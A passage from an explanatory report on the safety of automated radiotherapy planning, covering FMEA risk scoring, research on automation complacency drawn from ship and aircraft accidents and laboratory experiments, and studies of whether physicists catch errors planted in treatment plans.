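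The checks helped less with isocentre errors caused by other markers than with those caused by the algorithm itself, probably because the same stray wire can cause errors in both algorithms. They did nothing for two of the failures, because the software can't detect whether a physician has really studied a plan or which dose the physician intended. The failure to review the plan kept its score of 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 and rose from fourth to second as other scores fell.

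The whole analysis covered 30 steps and found 68 failure modes with 113 causes. At least one added check applied to 79 of the causes. The mean RPN fell from 91 to 68, and the number of entries scoring 200 or more fell from 15 to 7. Before three physicists scored the list, six others at four centres in South Africa and Botswana reviewed it and found no substantial mismatch with their own practice. The makers of the commercial planning and dose-checking software used in the system partly funded the work.

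### The wider analysis of the same system

Nealon and colleagues analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant's automated contouring and planning more broadly than Kisling and colleagues, who had earlier studied one technique for one cancer. Physicists, a physician, therapists, planners, developers and quality specialists scored the failure modes in twenty 90-minute meetings. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group of the 290 failure modes involved editing, reviewing and uploading contours, the steps where people handle the software's output.

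Nealon and colleagues attributed the top ten failure modes to automation bias, operator errors and software errors, and most of the high-risk failures to the first two. The team assigned these causes by judgement before the system went into clinical use, and nobody had observed users behaving in these ways. The labels can also be arbitrary. Nealon's team classified the omission of a necessary physics check as automation bias, while Nair and colleagues classified a very similar omission as an operator error, because the user was mistaken about who was responsible. In either case, a clinic would probably need to name the person who does the check.

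The mean RPN was 56.3 and the highest was 486. The team chose 125 as the threshold for action, and 21 failure modes exceeded it. The developers removed unnecessary entries from the user interface and improved the training on reviewing the output. When the team scored the failures again, the mean had fallen to 33.7 and the highest to 288.

### Why eight centres worried most about the reviewer

In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues (2025) asked eight European centres to score the risks of a hypothetical workflow. After the scan, software did everything until a radiation oncologist and a physicist reviewed the finished plan. The workflow included no automatic checks. All eight centres already used software to contour organs, but only five had experience automating a workflow.

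Some centres score more harshly than others, so the researchers divided each score for occurrence, severity and detectability by the centre's highest score for that factor. They then multiplied the three results to get a normalised risk. A value of 1 would mean that a failure mode had received the centre's top score on all three factors. For each step, they took the normalised risk of the worst failure mode at each centre and averaged it across the eight centres.

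| Step | Mean normalised risk |
|---|---|
| Manual review | 0.46 |
| Auto-contouring | 0.44 |
| Automatic treatment planning | 0.25 |
| CT scan and patient preparation | 0.25 |
| Assigning the patient to the workflow | 0.18 |
| Software that runs the workflow | 0.07 |

Normalising the scores made the centres easier to compare but removed information about the absolute level of risk, so a value of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of reviews fail. The order of the top two steps also means little, because scores varied a lot between centres, with standard deviations of 0.17 for manual review and 0.20 for auto-contouring. The gap between those two steps and the software that runs the workflow is much more convincing.

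That software scored low because faults in it were expected to be rare. De Kerf and colleagues add that a hard-to-detect software fault could affect many patients. The exercise also made manual review look more dangerous by including no other safeguard. Automatic checks might have changed the score for review considerably. The two studies are not fully independent evidence that review is a weak point, because the centres started from a list that drew partly on Nealon and colleagues' work.

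### Mid-sized errors

De Kerf and colleagues argue that reviewers most need to catch "mid-level" errors. Large deviations are easy to see, and small ones have little clinical effect. Errors in between can be big enough to matter to the patient and still look plausible.

The multiplication in the RPN gives the same result. Suppose three errors are equally common, and a high detectability score means an error is hard to detect. A gross error scores 9 for severity and 1 for detectability, a trivial one scores 1 and 9, and a medium one scores 5 and 5. The product of the two scores is 9 for the gross and trivial errors and 25 for the medium one, so the medium error ranks highest. These numbers are invented, but Court and colleagues' margin errors fit the description of a medium error. On the correct planning target volumes, the median dose reaching 98% of the volume fell from 46.2 to 43.6 gray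 for the seminal vesicles and from 44.9 to 41.8 gray for the pelvic lymph nodes. Both doses missed the goal of 44.65 gray, and nobody could see the shortfall by looking at the outlines.

De Kerf and colleagues' argument assumes that reviewers can see when an error is large. The physicists in Panama did not recalculate the treatment times, and for months they approved times that were double what they should have been. Small errors also matter more when software repeats them across many patients. The argument is therefore useful for training people to review single plans, but it is a poor reason to ignore the largest or smallest errors.

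### How far to trust the scores

The scores are mostly educated guesses. Kisling and colleagues had some data for occurrence, because they had run the software on about 500 patient scans. A fault that happened twice received a 6, which means a rate below 0.5%. But most of the failure modes on their list never occurred in those tests, so the physicists estimated their frequency from experience.

Experts also disagree about how to score failure modes. In *Evaluating Risk in Treating Prostate Cancer with Radiation*, five physicians scored 173 failure modes with moderate agreement, at 0.626 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. In a study by Rangel and colleagues, nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario developed and scored a list of failure modes over about three years. Even after discussion, the physicists agreed less about detectability than about occurrence or severity,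 which is a particular problem for silent failures.

Nair and colleagues used four language models to suggest failure modes that the two earlier analyses of the Radiation Planning Assistant had missed. The models made 190 suggestions, and 79 remained after the team removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. The models gave these 79 a mean RPN of 110, whereas the experts gave them 36. The experts know the system, so their scores are probably more realistic, but the team did not check either set against actual failures. The new suggestions show that two careful analyses had left gaps. The highest-scoring one was a user who skips quality checks because the software seems to have done them, which the experts gave an RPN of 8 × 5 × 9 = 360.

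Multiplying the scores is also a problem because they are ordinal, which means that they rank failures but the steps between them are not equal. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The product therefore looks more exact than it is, and an RPN of 400 does not mean twice the risk of 200. Rangel and colleagues found that choosing the wrong version of a plan, with a major effect on the dose that could be catastrophic for the patient, had the same RPN of 72 as a collision between parts of the treatment machine.

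Small disagreements over scores can also change the ranking. If Kisling's team had given the badly placed beam opening a 5 instead of a 4 for detectability after the added checks, its RPN would have been 350, and it would have replaced the isocentre error at the top of the list.

The reported improvements have the weakest support. Kisling and colleagues estimated how many errors their added checks would catch rather than measuring it. They agreed on whether each check was very, moderately or somewhat effective, and assumed that 20%, 50% or 80%, respectively, of the previously undetected errors would still get through. They then converted the result back into a detectability score, so the fall in the mean RPN from 91 to 68 follows from those assumptions. Nealon and colleagues concluded from their lower scores that FMEA is an effective way to reduce risk, but those scores came from people who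 knew what had changed and expected it to help. The changes may well have made the system safer, but the scores alone are not enough to establish that.

An RPN also does not reflect how many patients a fault can affect. Rangel and colleagues estimated that 8 of their 35 failure modes in the planning system, and 6 of 17 in the treatment machine, could affect multiple patients. They suggested adding a fourth score for this.

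### The case for using FMEA anyway

Defenders reply that FMEA is meant to set priorities, not to measure risk. Kisling and colleagues acknowledge that the method is subjective and that its results may not represent the true risk. A hospital about to introduce a new system has no failure records from it but must still decide what to check first. Rough scores can help with that decision, and listing the possible failures forces people from different professions to go through the workflow together.

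The experience in Würzburg supports part of this defence. The team had listed 122 failure modes before treating patients. Staff then reported 126 irregularities in the first year, 66 of them in adaptive treatments, and many of the predicted failures happened or nearly happened. The team had not predicted others. Some targets only just fitted within the machine's field in the first plan, and later they no longer fitted because the patient had shifted or the anatomy had changed. The machine could not add a second isocentre, so the adapted plan was unusable. One of the hospital's safety measures also created a new risk, which ranked second in the new analysis. Staff had to enter each adaptive session by hand in a second record system, and a forgotten entry could lead to the wrong number of treatments.

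Wegener and colleagues' records, like the survey of American hospitals, include only problems that somebody had noticed. Their comparison is therefore better evidence of how well experts foresee visible problems than of how well they foresee silent ones.

The defence is stronger for the list than for the exact ranking, because a single point can change the order, and priorities depend on that order. Rangel and colleagues tried an alternative to multiplying the scores, a method from the car industry called action priority. It uses a table to classify each failure as high, medium or low priority, with severity counting most and detectability least. On their main set of scores, it selected 7 of the 63 failure modes. The usual rules selected 30, including those 7. Action priority also took less than half the time. But it uses the same estimates, and could give some silent failures a lower priority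 because detectability counts least.

In *Systems-theoretic process analysis of a CT-guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) examined the instructions that pass between people and machines and asked when each could be unsafe, for example because it comes too late or rests on wrong information. This method does not start from a list of broken parts, so it suits workflows that combine several manufacturers' products. These workflows can fail even when each product works as designed.

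None of these methods can measure how often a hospital's reviewers will miss a wrong margin. Measuring that requires putting wrong margins into plans and counting how many the reviewers catch. Court and colleagues did this and found that physics review did not reliably catch them.

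## Automation complacency: why people stop checking reliable machines

Much of the research on why people miss a machine's errors comes from outside medicine. Accident investigators have reconstructed what a ship's or aircraft's equipment displayed and how the crew responded. Psychologists have asked volunteers to supervise simulated equipment and counted how many failures the volunteers caught. Both groups use the term "automation complacency", though some researchers doubt that it explains anything.

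### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The sea was calm, visibility was good, and the ship was 17 nautical miles west of where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

According to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and compass heading. These estimates took no account of the wind and current, which were slowly pushing the ship westwards, so the receiver continued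 to place it on the planned route. The crew did not notice the error for about 34 hours.

The receiver did give some warning. It chirped for one second, and from then on its small screen showed the letters "SOL" and "DR", which meant that it had no valid satellite position and was using dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, so the officer on watch probably could not hear the chirp. The receiver had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The officers knew what the letters meant and read the ship's position from the same screen every hour, yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.

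The receiver also marked its data as invalid when it sent them to the autopilot. A different company had made the autopilot, and its designers expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank fields or a frozen position. They had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark, so it treated the estimates as satellite positions and showed the ship on course on the radar map. The NTSB called this a "silent" failure and concluded that an FMEA would probably have revealed the weakness.

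The crew had several other ways to discover the error.

| Check | What happened | Independent of the GPS receiver? |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's position alarm | It compared the receiver's estimate with a second estimate from the same speed and compass data | No |
| Hourly position on the chart | Officers copied it from the receiver | No |
| Captain's visits to the bridge | He looked at the chart and the radar map, and asked about the buoys | Partly |
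| Loran-C, a radio system with transmitters on land | The second officer considered it a backup in case the GPS failed | Yes |
| Depth alarm | It was still at the harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3 | Yes |
| First buoy of the shipping lane | The chief officer mistook another buoy for it on the radar | Yes |
| Second buoy | The second officer did not see it but told the captain that he had | Yes |
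| Lookouts | They reported red lights and later blue and white water, but the second officer took no action | Yes |

The first two checks could not have worked, however careful the officers were. The position alarm sounded only if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also estimating its position from the same data, the two almost always agreed. The hourly manual plots used the receiver's position, so they repeated its error. A radiotherapy plan's dose summary has the same weakness when the plan's margin is wrong.

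The other checks could have worked. Loran-C showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had failed earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. and found their positions about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far the ship had drifted by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two systems. At its usual setting, the depth alarm might have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

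The misidentified buoy shows how a wrong display can distort the way people interpret independent evidence, and it looks like a case of automation bias. The chief officer expected the buoy at a certain time and place because of the GPS position, and a different buoy happened to appear on the radar just then. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but he thought a visual check was unnecessary because the display showed the ship on course.

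The NTSB also found that the officers paid little attention to the receiver partly because it had been reliable for more than three years. When satellite reception was poor, the map on the radar screen used to jump about and the position alarm usually sounded. The officers had therefore come to rely on the alarm, which should have been the backup, instead of reading the receiver's display. In February 1995 the company moved the antenna to improve reception, and complaints about the jumping map became much rarer. The better reception probably gave the officers even less reason to look at the receiver.

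The NTSB's list of probable causes included the officers' "overreliance" on the automation, the second officer's failure to act on several clues, inadequate training and poor design. None of the officers had served on a ship with such a system before, and they had learned to use it on the job. The autopilot's manual included a warning that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

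### One faulty sensor near Amsterdam

The officers on the Royal Majesty had more than a day to find the error. The crew of a Turkish Airlines flight from Istanbul had much less time before their aircraft crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam in February 2009. The crash killed nine people, including all three pilots, and injured 120.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes how a single wrong measurement led to the crash. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left altimeter read −8 feet, but the system did not recognise the error, so it did not switch to the altimeter on the right. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter's reading and reduced thrust to a minimum, as it normally does just before touchdown.

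The autopilot, meanwhile, was using the correct height from the right altimeter. It raised the nose to keep the aircraft on the proper path to the runway, and the aircraft lost speed. "RETARD" appeared on the pilots' displays to indicate the landing mode. The speed later fell below the selected 144 knots, and at 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator began to flash. The pilots did not respond until a stall warning sounded at 460 feet. They were still working through the landing checklist, which the airline required them to finish before descending below 1,000 feet.

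The Dutch Safety Board acknowledged that the pilots could not have known that the autothrottle was using the wrong height. Their manuals had no procedure for such an error, and their training had not covered the connection between the two systems. But they could have seen the falling speed and the raised nose on their instruments. One of the three pilots was there specifically to observe the flight, and he did not prevent the accident either. The Board also found that the crew did not carry out the stall recovery correctly, so poor monitoring was only part of the cause.

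### The task that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, that automation tends to give people a task they are badly suited for. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators must then do whatever the designers could not automate, monitor the machine, and take over when it fails.

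Bainbridge's first objection was that people cannot reliably monitor for unlikely faults. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people became less effective after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. She concluded that people need an automatic alarm. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen it work for a long time will not monitor it well either.

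Monitoring also requires knowledge that people maintain by doing the work themselves. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. The same may happen in radiotherapy. A physician who has outlined hundreds of prostates by hand has a good idea of where the outline should run, but one who has mostly approved the software's outlines may not.

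If designers choose a computer because it can consider more factors than a person, and do so faster, the person supervising it cannot retrace its decisions. The supervisor can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, even though designers may have chosen a computer because human judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Some of her observations fit the later accidents closely. She noted that plants often make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as the officers of the Royal Majesty apparently did every hour. She also warned that an automatic system can hide a failure by compensating for it, and advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Near Amsterdam, the autopilot raised the nose to make up for the lost thrust, which kept the aircraft on the correct path while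 it slowed down.

The argument about attention applies less directly to someone reviewing a treatment plan. The laboratory studies tested people who waited for rare signals with little else to do, whereas a reviewer works through the contours and doses of one patient after another. The arguments about skill and about judging a faster machine apply more directly. Bainbridge supported them with examples and earlier research but did not test them experimentally.

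### Steady and changing reliability

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether experience with a machine makes people worse at noticing its failures. The experiment became the model for many later studies and is better known from a 1993 journal article by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh.

Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on a simulated flight display. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to keep them at the right level, and supervised software that monitored four meters. In each ten-minute block, 16 faults made a meter's pointer shift from its normal position. If the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it. If the software missed it, the green "OK" light stayed on, so only the pointer showed that anything was wrong. The participant then had 10 seconds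 to press the right key before the fault disappeared.

For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of the group, and 9 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between these two levels from block to block, so the two groups had the same number of missed faults to catch on average. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

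The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the first block. In every later block, the group with changing reliability caught significantly more faults, and its detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block. The group with constant reliability continued to do poorly, catching only about a third of the faults the software missed on average, according to the 1993 article. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

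More surprisingly, within the constant group it made no significant difference whether the software missed 2 of 16 faults or 7. This fits the researchers' expectation that people would form an early opinion of a steady machine and then stop revising it. But the subgroups had only about six people each, so the result is weak evidence that the level of reliability does not matter. The experiment is better evidence for the effect of steady performance than for the effect of high reliability, although people often cite it for both.

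In the 1993 article's second experiment, participants only had to supervise the meters. They caught nearly all the faults the software missed, whether its reliability was constant or changing. So participants in the first experiment could probably recognise a shifted pointer but were attending to something else.

The failures in these experiments were also much more frequent than the ones that matter in a hospital. Even the better software missed two faults every ten minutes, while a planning program may go for months without a serious error. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also be a problem with software that is at least 99% reliable, but they did not test this in the experiment.

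### Competition for attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier research and proposed that attention is the common factor in complacency and automation bias. People with several tasks have to divide their attention. A manual task gets worse as soon as they neglect it, so they keep returning to it. Neglecting a reliable automated task usually has no visible consequence, so they come to believe they can safely pay it less attention.

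This can lead to both omission and commission errors. A person may not look at the display, or may look at it without taking in what it shows. The second would explain how the ship's officers could read the coordinates every hour and miss the letters on the same small screen, and why a doctor who follows a computer's advice can overlook a contradictory finding in plain view.

The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. People who practice with a reliable machine mostly learn that it rarely fails. The review also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

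Some independent evidence supports the role of attention. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people responded faster to changes on the meters when software took over one of their other tasks, though the benefit faded with practice. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which failure to monitor was the main problem. The most common reason for that failure in the analysis was distraction by another task.

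Other findings fit the theory less well. Gawron also reports a study in which 40 students completed a questionnaire on their tendency towards complacency, then did much the same three tasks as in Parasuraman's experiment. Students with high scores did worse at monitoring, but they also did worse with the joystick. If they had simply moved their attention from the meters to the joystick, they should have done better with it. Complacency scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as overlooking road signs. The complacency questionnaire may therefore partly measure general inattentiveness.

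People do not always rely too much on automation. In an experiment by Victor Riley, summarised by Gawron, only 35% of students chose to use an automated aid under normal conditions, and 50% did when they were busy. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third kept using the aid for as long as it was failing. Gawron's summary does not show whether they missed the failure or decided to use the aid anyway.

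### First failures, rare targets and higher automation

A machine's first failure is harder to study, because each participant can experience it only once. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system with advice from a computer. The computer gave correct advice several times in a row, then, without warning, gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice.

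Both groups did worse than before, but wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice did. People who received no advice mainly took longer, presumably because they noticed it was missing and had to work out the answer themselves. This is a problem for automated planning, where silent failures usually resemble wrong advice and give the reviewer no obvious reason to redo the plan from scratch.

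Even without automation, people also miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

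Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, suspected that many of these misses were slips of the finger by people used to pressing "no". When participants could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. In later experiments with more difficult images, it persisted despite corrections, so slips probably explain only part of it. Radiologists seem to be affected too, since in a 2013 study they missed 30% of breast cancers mixed into their routine work but only 12% in a test where half of the cases were cancers.

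The low-prevalence effect may add to complacency among reviewers of automated plans. As software improves and faulty plans become rarer, reviewers may miss a larger share of them. In a hypothetical example, software produces 100 faulty plans in 1,000 and reviewers miss 10% of them, so 10 reach patients. If better software produces only 10 faulty plans in 1,000 and reviewers miss 30% of them, 3 reach patients. If the remaining faults are no more harmful than the earlier ones, patients are safer, but by less than the tenfold improvement in the software would suggest.

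How much of the work the software does may also matter. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. The disadvantage was greatest when the software went from helping people interpret information to choosing what to do. In radiotherapy, the equivalent might be going from software that drafts contours to software that delivers a finished plan.

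Most of those experiments tested students on simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the same pattern among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested their prediction. Professionals with good displays and a detailed understanding of their plant may be able to avoid the disadvantage, but it is too early to assume the same of radiotherapy reviewers, whose displays and training differ widely between clinics.

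### When it makes sense not to check

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone who supervises several systems cannot watch them all constantly, so they should look most often at those that fail frequently or cause the most harm, and only occasionally at a very reliable one. They will sometimes miss a failure even with the best possible schedule. Researchers therefore have to work out how often someone should have checked before calling them complacent.

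A simple version of this calculation compares the benefit of a check with its cost. Let p be the probability that a plan is faulty, q the probability that the check would catch the fault, and H the harm if nobody does. C is the cost of the check, in the same units as the harm. A check is worthwhile if

p × q × H > C

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and catches 60% of faults, and the clinic would spend 10,000 minutes of staff time to prevent the harm from one faulty plan. If one plan in 500 is faulty, the expected benefit of checking a plan is 0.002 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 12 minutes. This is more than the 10 minutes the check takes, so the reviewer should do it. If better software reduces the rate to one in 2,000, the benefit falls to 3 minutes, and the time is better spent on something else. The break-even point is one faulty plan in 600.

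The formula also implies that a poor check may not be worth doing even when a missed fault would be serious. If a glance at the dose summary catches only 1% of wrong margins, its benefit at the original fault rate is 0.2 minutes. A reviewer who skips the glance loses little, and a clinic would gain more from a better check than from telling reviewers to be more careful.

This objection is a serious problem for the experiments on constant and changing reliability. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, and a missed fault disappeared after 10 seconds, so participants who largely ignored the meters may have chosen sensibly. The group with changing reliability caught more faults under the same instructions, but it also had more reason to doubt the software. The comparison shows that steady performance reduces checking, but not whether the constant group checked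 too little or the other group checked more than necessary.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), participants supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of a computer that diagnosed faults. The researchers determined in advance which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis, then recorded which ones participants opened. On average, participants opened fewer than they needed. This method measures how people check, regardless of whether they happen to miss a failure. It assumes that a complete check is worth the time and effort, which was reasonable in the experiment because the participants' job was to verify the diagnosis.

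Reviewers also rarely know p, the probability of a fault. They estimate it from the faults they have noticed, and silent failures are by definition hard to notice. Even 300 plans without a fault would be compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 100, well above the break-even point of 1 in 600. If a reviewer's check catches only 60% of faults, it would take about 3,000 plans without a detected fault to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below that point, and most reviewers will feel sure of the software long before then.

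Skipping a check also saves the reviewer 10 minutes, while the patient bears the risk of an underdose. If the fault is in shared software, one successful check can protect every later patient, which makes H much larger than it appears from a single case. A reviewer who skips a check may therefore be acting sensibly, given a heavy workload and the machine's good record, but the clinic may still be checking too little.

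The argument does little to excuse the officers of the Royal Majesty. They already went to the chart room every hour to plot the ship's position, and the Loran-C receiver was in the same room. Comparing its reading with the plotted position would have taken very little time, and an error could have endangered 1,509 people.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, raised the more fundamental objection that "complacency" renames what it is supposed to explain. An investigator finds that a pilot missed a warning and concludes that the pilot was complacent, but the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. Such an explanation fits any accident after the fact, so no evidence can refute it.

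They also criticised definitions that replace one vague term with another. NASA's incident reporting system, for example, defines complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance because of an unjustified assumption that all is well. This definition combines a feeling, a belief and a behaviour, but an investigator can usually establish only the behaviour. The complacency questionnaire that Gawron describes has the same weakness. Its items fall into groups such as trust, reliance and confidence, and one item asks whether cash machines save time compared with a bank teller. Someone who agrees that they do may still check their bank statements carefully.

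Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation*, defended such concepts on the grounds that researchers can measure them and use them to make predictions that could prove wrong. The experiments with the meters support this defence to some extent. The researchers predicted in advance which group would catch fewer faults, and the results could have contradicted that prediction or the prediction that the effect depends on competing tasks.

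The defence works better for experiments than for accident reports. An experimenter can give two groups different machines and compare how often they check, while an investigator has only one crew and already knows that the ship ran aground. The NTSB's finding that the officers relied too much on the automation mostly restates the fact that they did not cross-check it. The NTSB also found that the position alarm used the same data as the receiver, that the warning lasted one second, and that the autopilot could not recognise invalid data. These findings are more useful because they identify things that somebody can change.

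Calling a reviewer complacent can also distract from such causes. A physicist who approves a plan with the wrong margin may have had too little time, no access to the intended margin, or a screen that showed the margin in small print among dozens of other numbers. Calling this "complacency" suggests that the physicist should try harder. It is safer to use the word only to describe behaviour, such as opening 3 of the 10 items that a proper check requires, and to investigate the reasons separately.

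*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later paper on Dekker's website, applies Bainbridge's approach to human factors research itself. It argues that specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a weakness and try to control it through training, procedures, design and automation, although few of these measures would work if people did not adapt them to the situation. The crew of the Royal Majesty had made such an adaptation after finding by trial and error that, when satellite reception was poor, they had to change the autopilot's mode before acknowledging the position alarm, or the autopilot would accept the wrong position. This made an awkward system usable, but it also taught them to wait for an alarm that did not sound on the last voyage.

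## Whether plan reviewers catch planted errors

In a hazard test, researchers plant errors in a workflow, ask people to review the work as usual, and count how many of the errors they catch. A clinic's records can't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because they contain only the errors that somebody found. If the test includes enough error-free plans, it can also measure false alarms.

### What an ordinary physics review catches

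For *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness of the physics plan review*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) planted 17 errors in six mock treatment charts. They chose errors that had scored highest for frequency and severity in incident reports. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a real treatment, and at least six reviewed each chart. The physicists caught the error in 67% of 113 opportunities (95% confidence interval 58 to 75%).

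Detection varied widely with the kind of error. When the planned dose differed from the prescription, the physicists noticed 92% of the time. They noticed a wrong isocentre 93% of the time if it appeared on the X-ray-like image that staff use to position the patient, but only 38% if it was in the planning system. Nobody noticed when a plan was based on the wrong CT scan, probably because its contours and dose fit that scan.

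Another common baseline is 63%, the share of past incidents that physics plan review could have detected. It comes from *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, in which Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each of 292 potentially severe incidents and 30 minor ones from the records of two clinics. Every other check could have detected less than half, and seven checks combined could have detected 97%. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that reviewers notice everything a check could reveal.

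In practice, reviewers notice much less. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors in radiation therapy*, found that physics review caught 47 (38%) of the 125 real errors that went through it and that it could have detected. At another American institution, Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes and incident reporting*, found that physics review caught 7 of 22 substandard plans. Incident records can understate the review's performance, because a physicist who corrects an error on the spot may not report it, but they can also overstate it, because they omit errors that nobody ever finds.

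The 97% for combined checks is also a poor guide to errors that several of the checks can't detect. For example, when staff measure the radiation during treatment, they check only that the machine delivers the plan as written, so a plan with the wrong margin will pass.

### Wrong margins in twenty automated plans

Court and colleagues tested this kind of error directly by planting it in five of 20 plans. Three of the five had an incorrect margin (3 mm), one had an incorrect prescription (66 gray), and one had both. Half of the 20 patients had difficult anatomy, which gave the reviewers other problems to find.

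Five medical physicists from one hospital, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed the plans in their usual planning software. They had the directive with the correct prescriptions and margins. The researchers left out the form on which the user had entered the numbers, because they assumed that a reviewer might not look at it, and provided no checklist, to avoid revealing what the test was about.

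The physicists did fairly well on prescriptions and never questioned a correct one, but the paper's figures for the wrong ones are inconsistent. It gives a total detection rate of 80%, while its results state that four of the five physicists caught the error in the first ten plans and three caught the errors in the second ten. The paper's list of cases shows one wrong prescription in the second ten, which makes the total 7 out of 10, or 70%. The results mention two, which would make it 10 out of 15, or 67%.

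Margins were much harder to check. Two physicists never commented on them and so missed all four errors. The other three caught every wrong margin but also flagged many correct ones. The table converts their specificities into numbers of plans. Its last column shows the probability of catching all four errors by flagging the same number of plans at random.

| Physicists who assessed margins | Wrong margins flagged | Correct margins flagged | Specificity | Chance of catching all four at random |
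|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 13% | 63% |
| Second | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 31% | 28% |
| Third | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 63% | 4% |

The first physicist caught all four errors but flagged 18 of the 20 plans, so the result is weak evidence that this physicist could recognise errors. Only the third physicist did clearly better than chance, and even that performance would be hard to use in a clinic. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, the third physicist would flag about 37 sound plans for each faulty one, and colleagues would probably soon stop taking the flags seriously.

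Two of the three physicists measured the margins with the software's ruler. This is difficult because a margin extends in three dimensions, while the ruler measures distance on a flat slice. Where the target's surface slopes at 45 degrees to the slice, a 3 mm margin measures about 4.2 mm, which a reviewer could easily mistake for the 4 mm that the directive requires towards the back.

The third physicist rebuilt the margins in the planning software and compared the outlines. But the Radiation Planning Assistant had created its outlines with a different company's software, and two programs can draw slightly different outlines from the same margin. Court and colleagues consider agreement to within 1 mm a reasonable expectation. At the back of the prostate, the correct and incorrect margins differ by only 1 mm, so a reviewer can't tell from a mismatch there which margin the user entered.

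As one of two aids, the researchers added "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the name of each target in the second ten plans. They concluded that this didn't help, and the reviewers seemed to pay little attention to the names. Specificity did rise for two of the three physicists who assessed margins, from 50% to 75% and from 13% to 50%. But the second ten plans were for different patients, and the physicists had already reviewed ten plans by then, so the labels may not have caused the rise.

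For the second aid, the physicists reviewed the first ten plans again with an added reference outline 5 mm outside the target. Specificity did not improve. The directive's margins were 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere, so a correct prostate outline should lie 1 mm inside the reference at the back and 1 mm outside it elsewhere. An incorrect one should lie 2 mm inside it all round. Reviewers would have had to work this out and then judge differences of a millimetre or two between outlines from different programs. One physicist who had ignored margins did start to flag them in this round, after learning that they were a concern.

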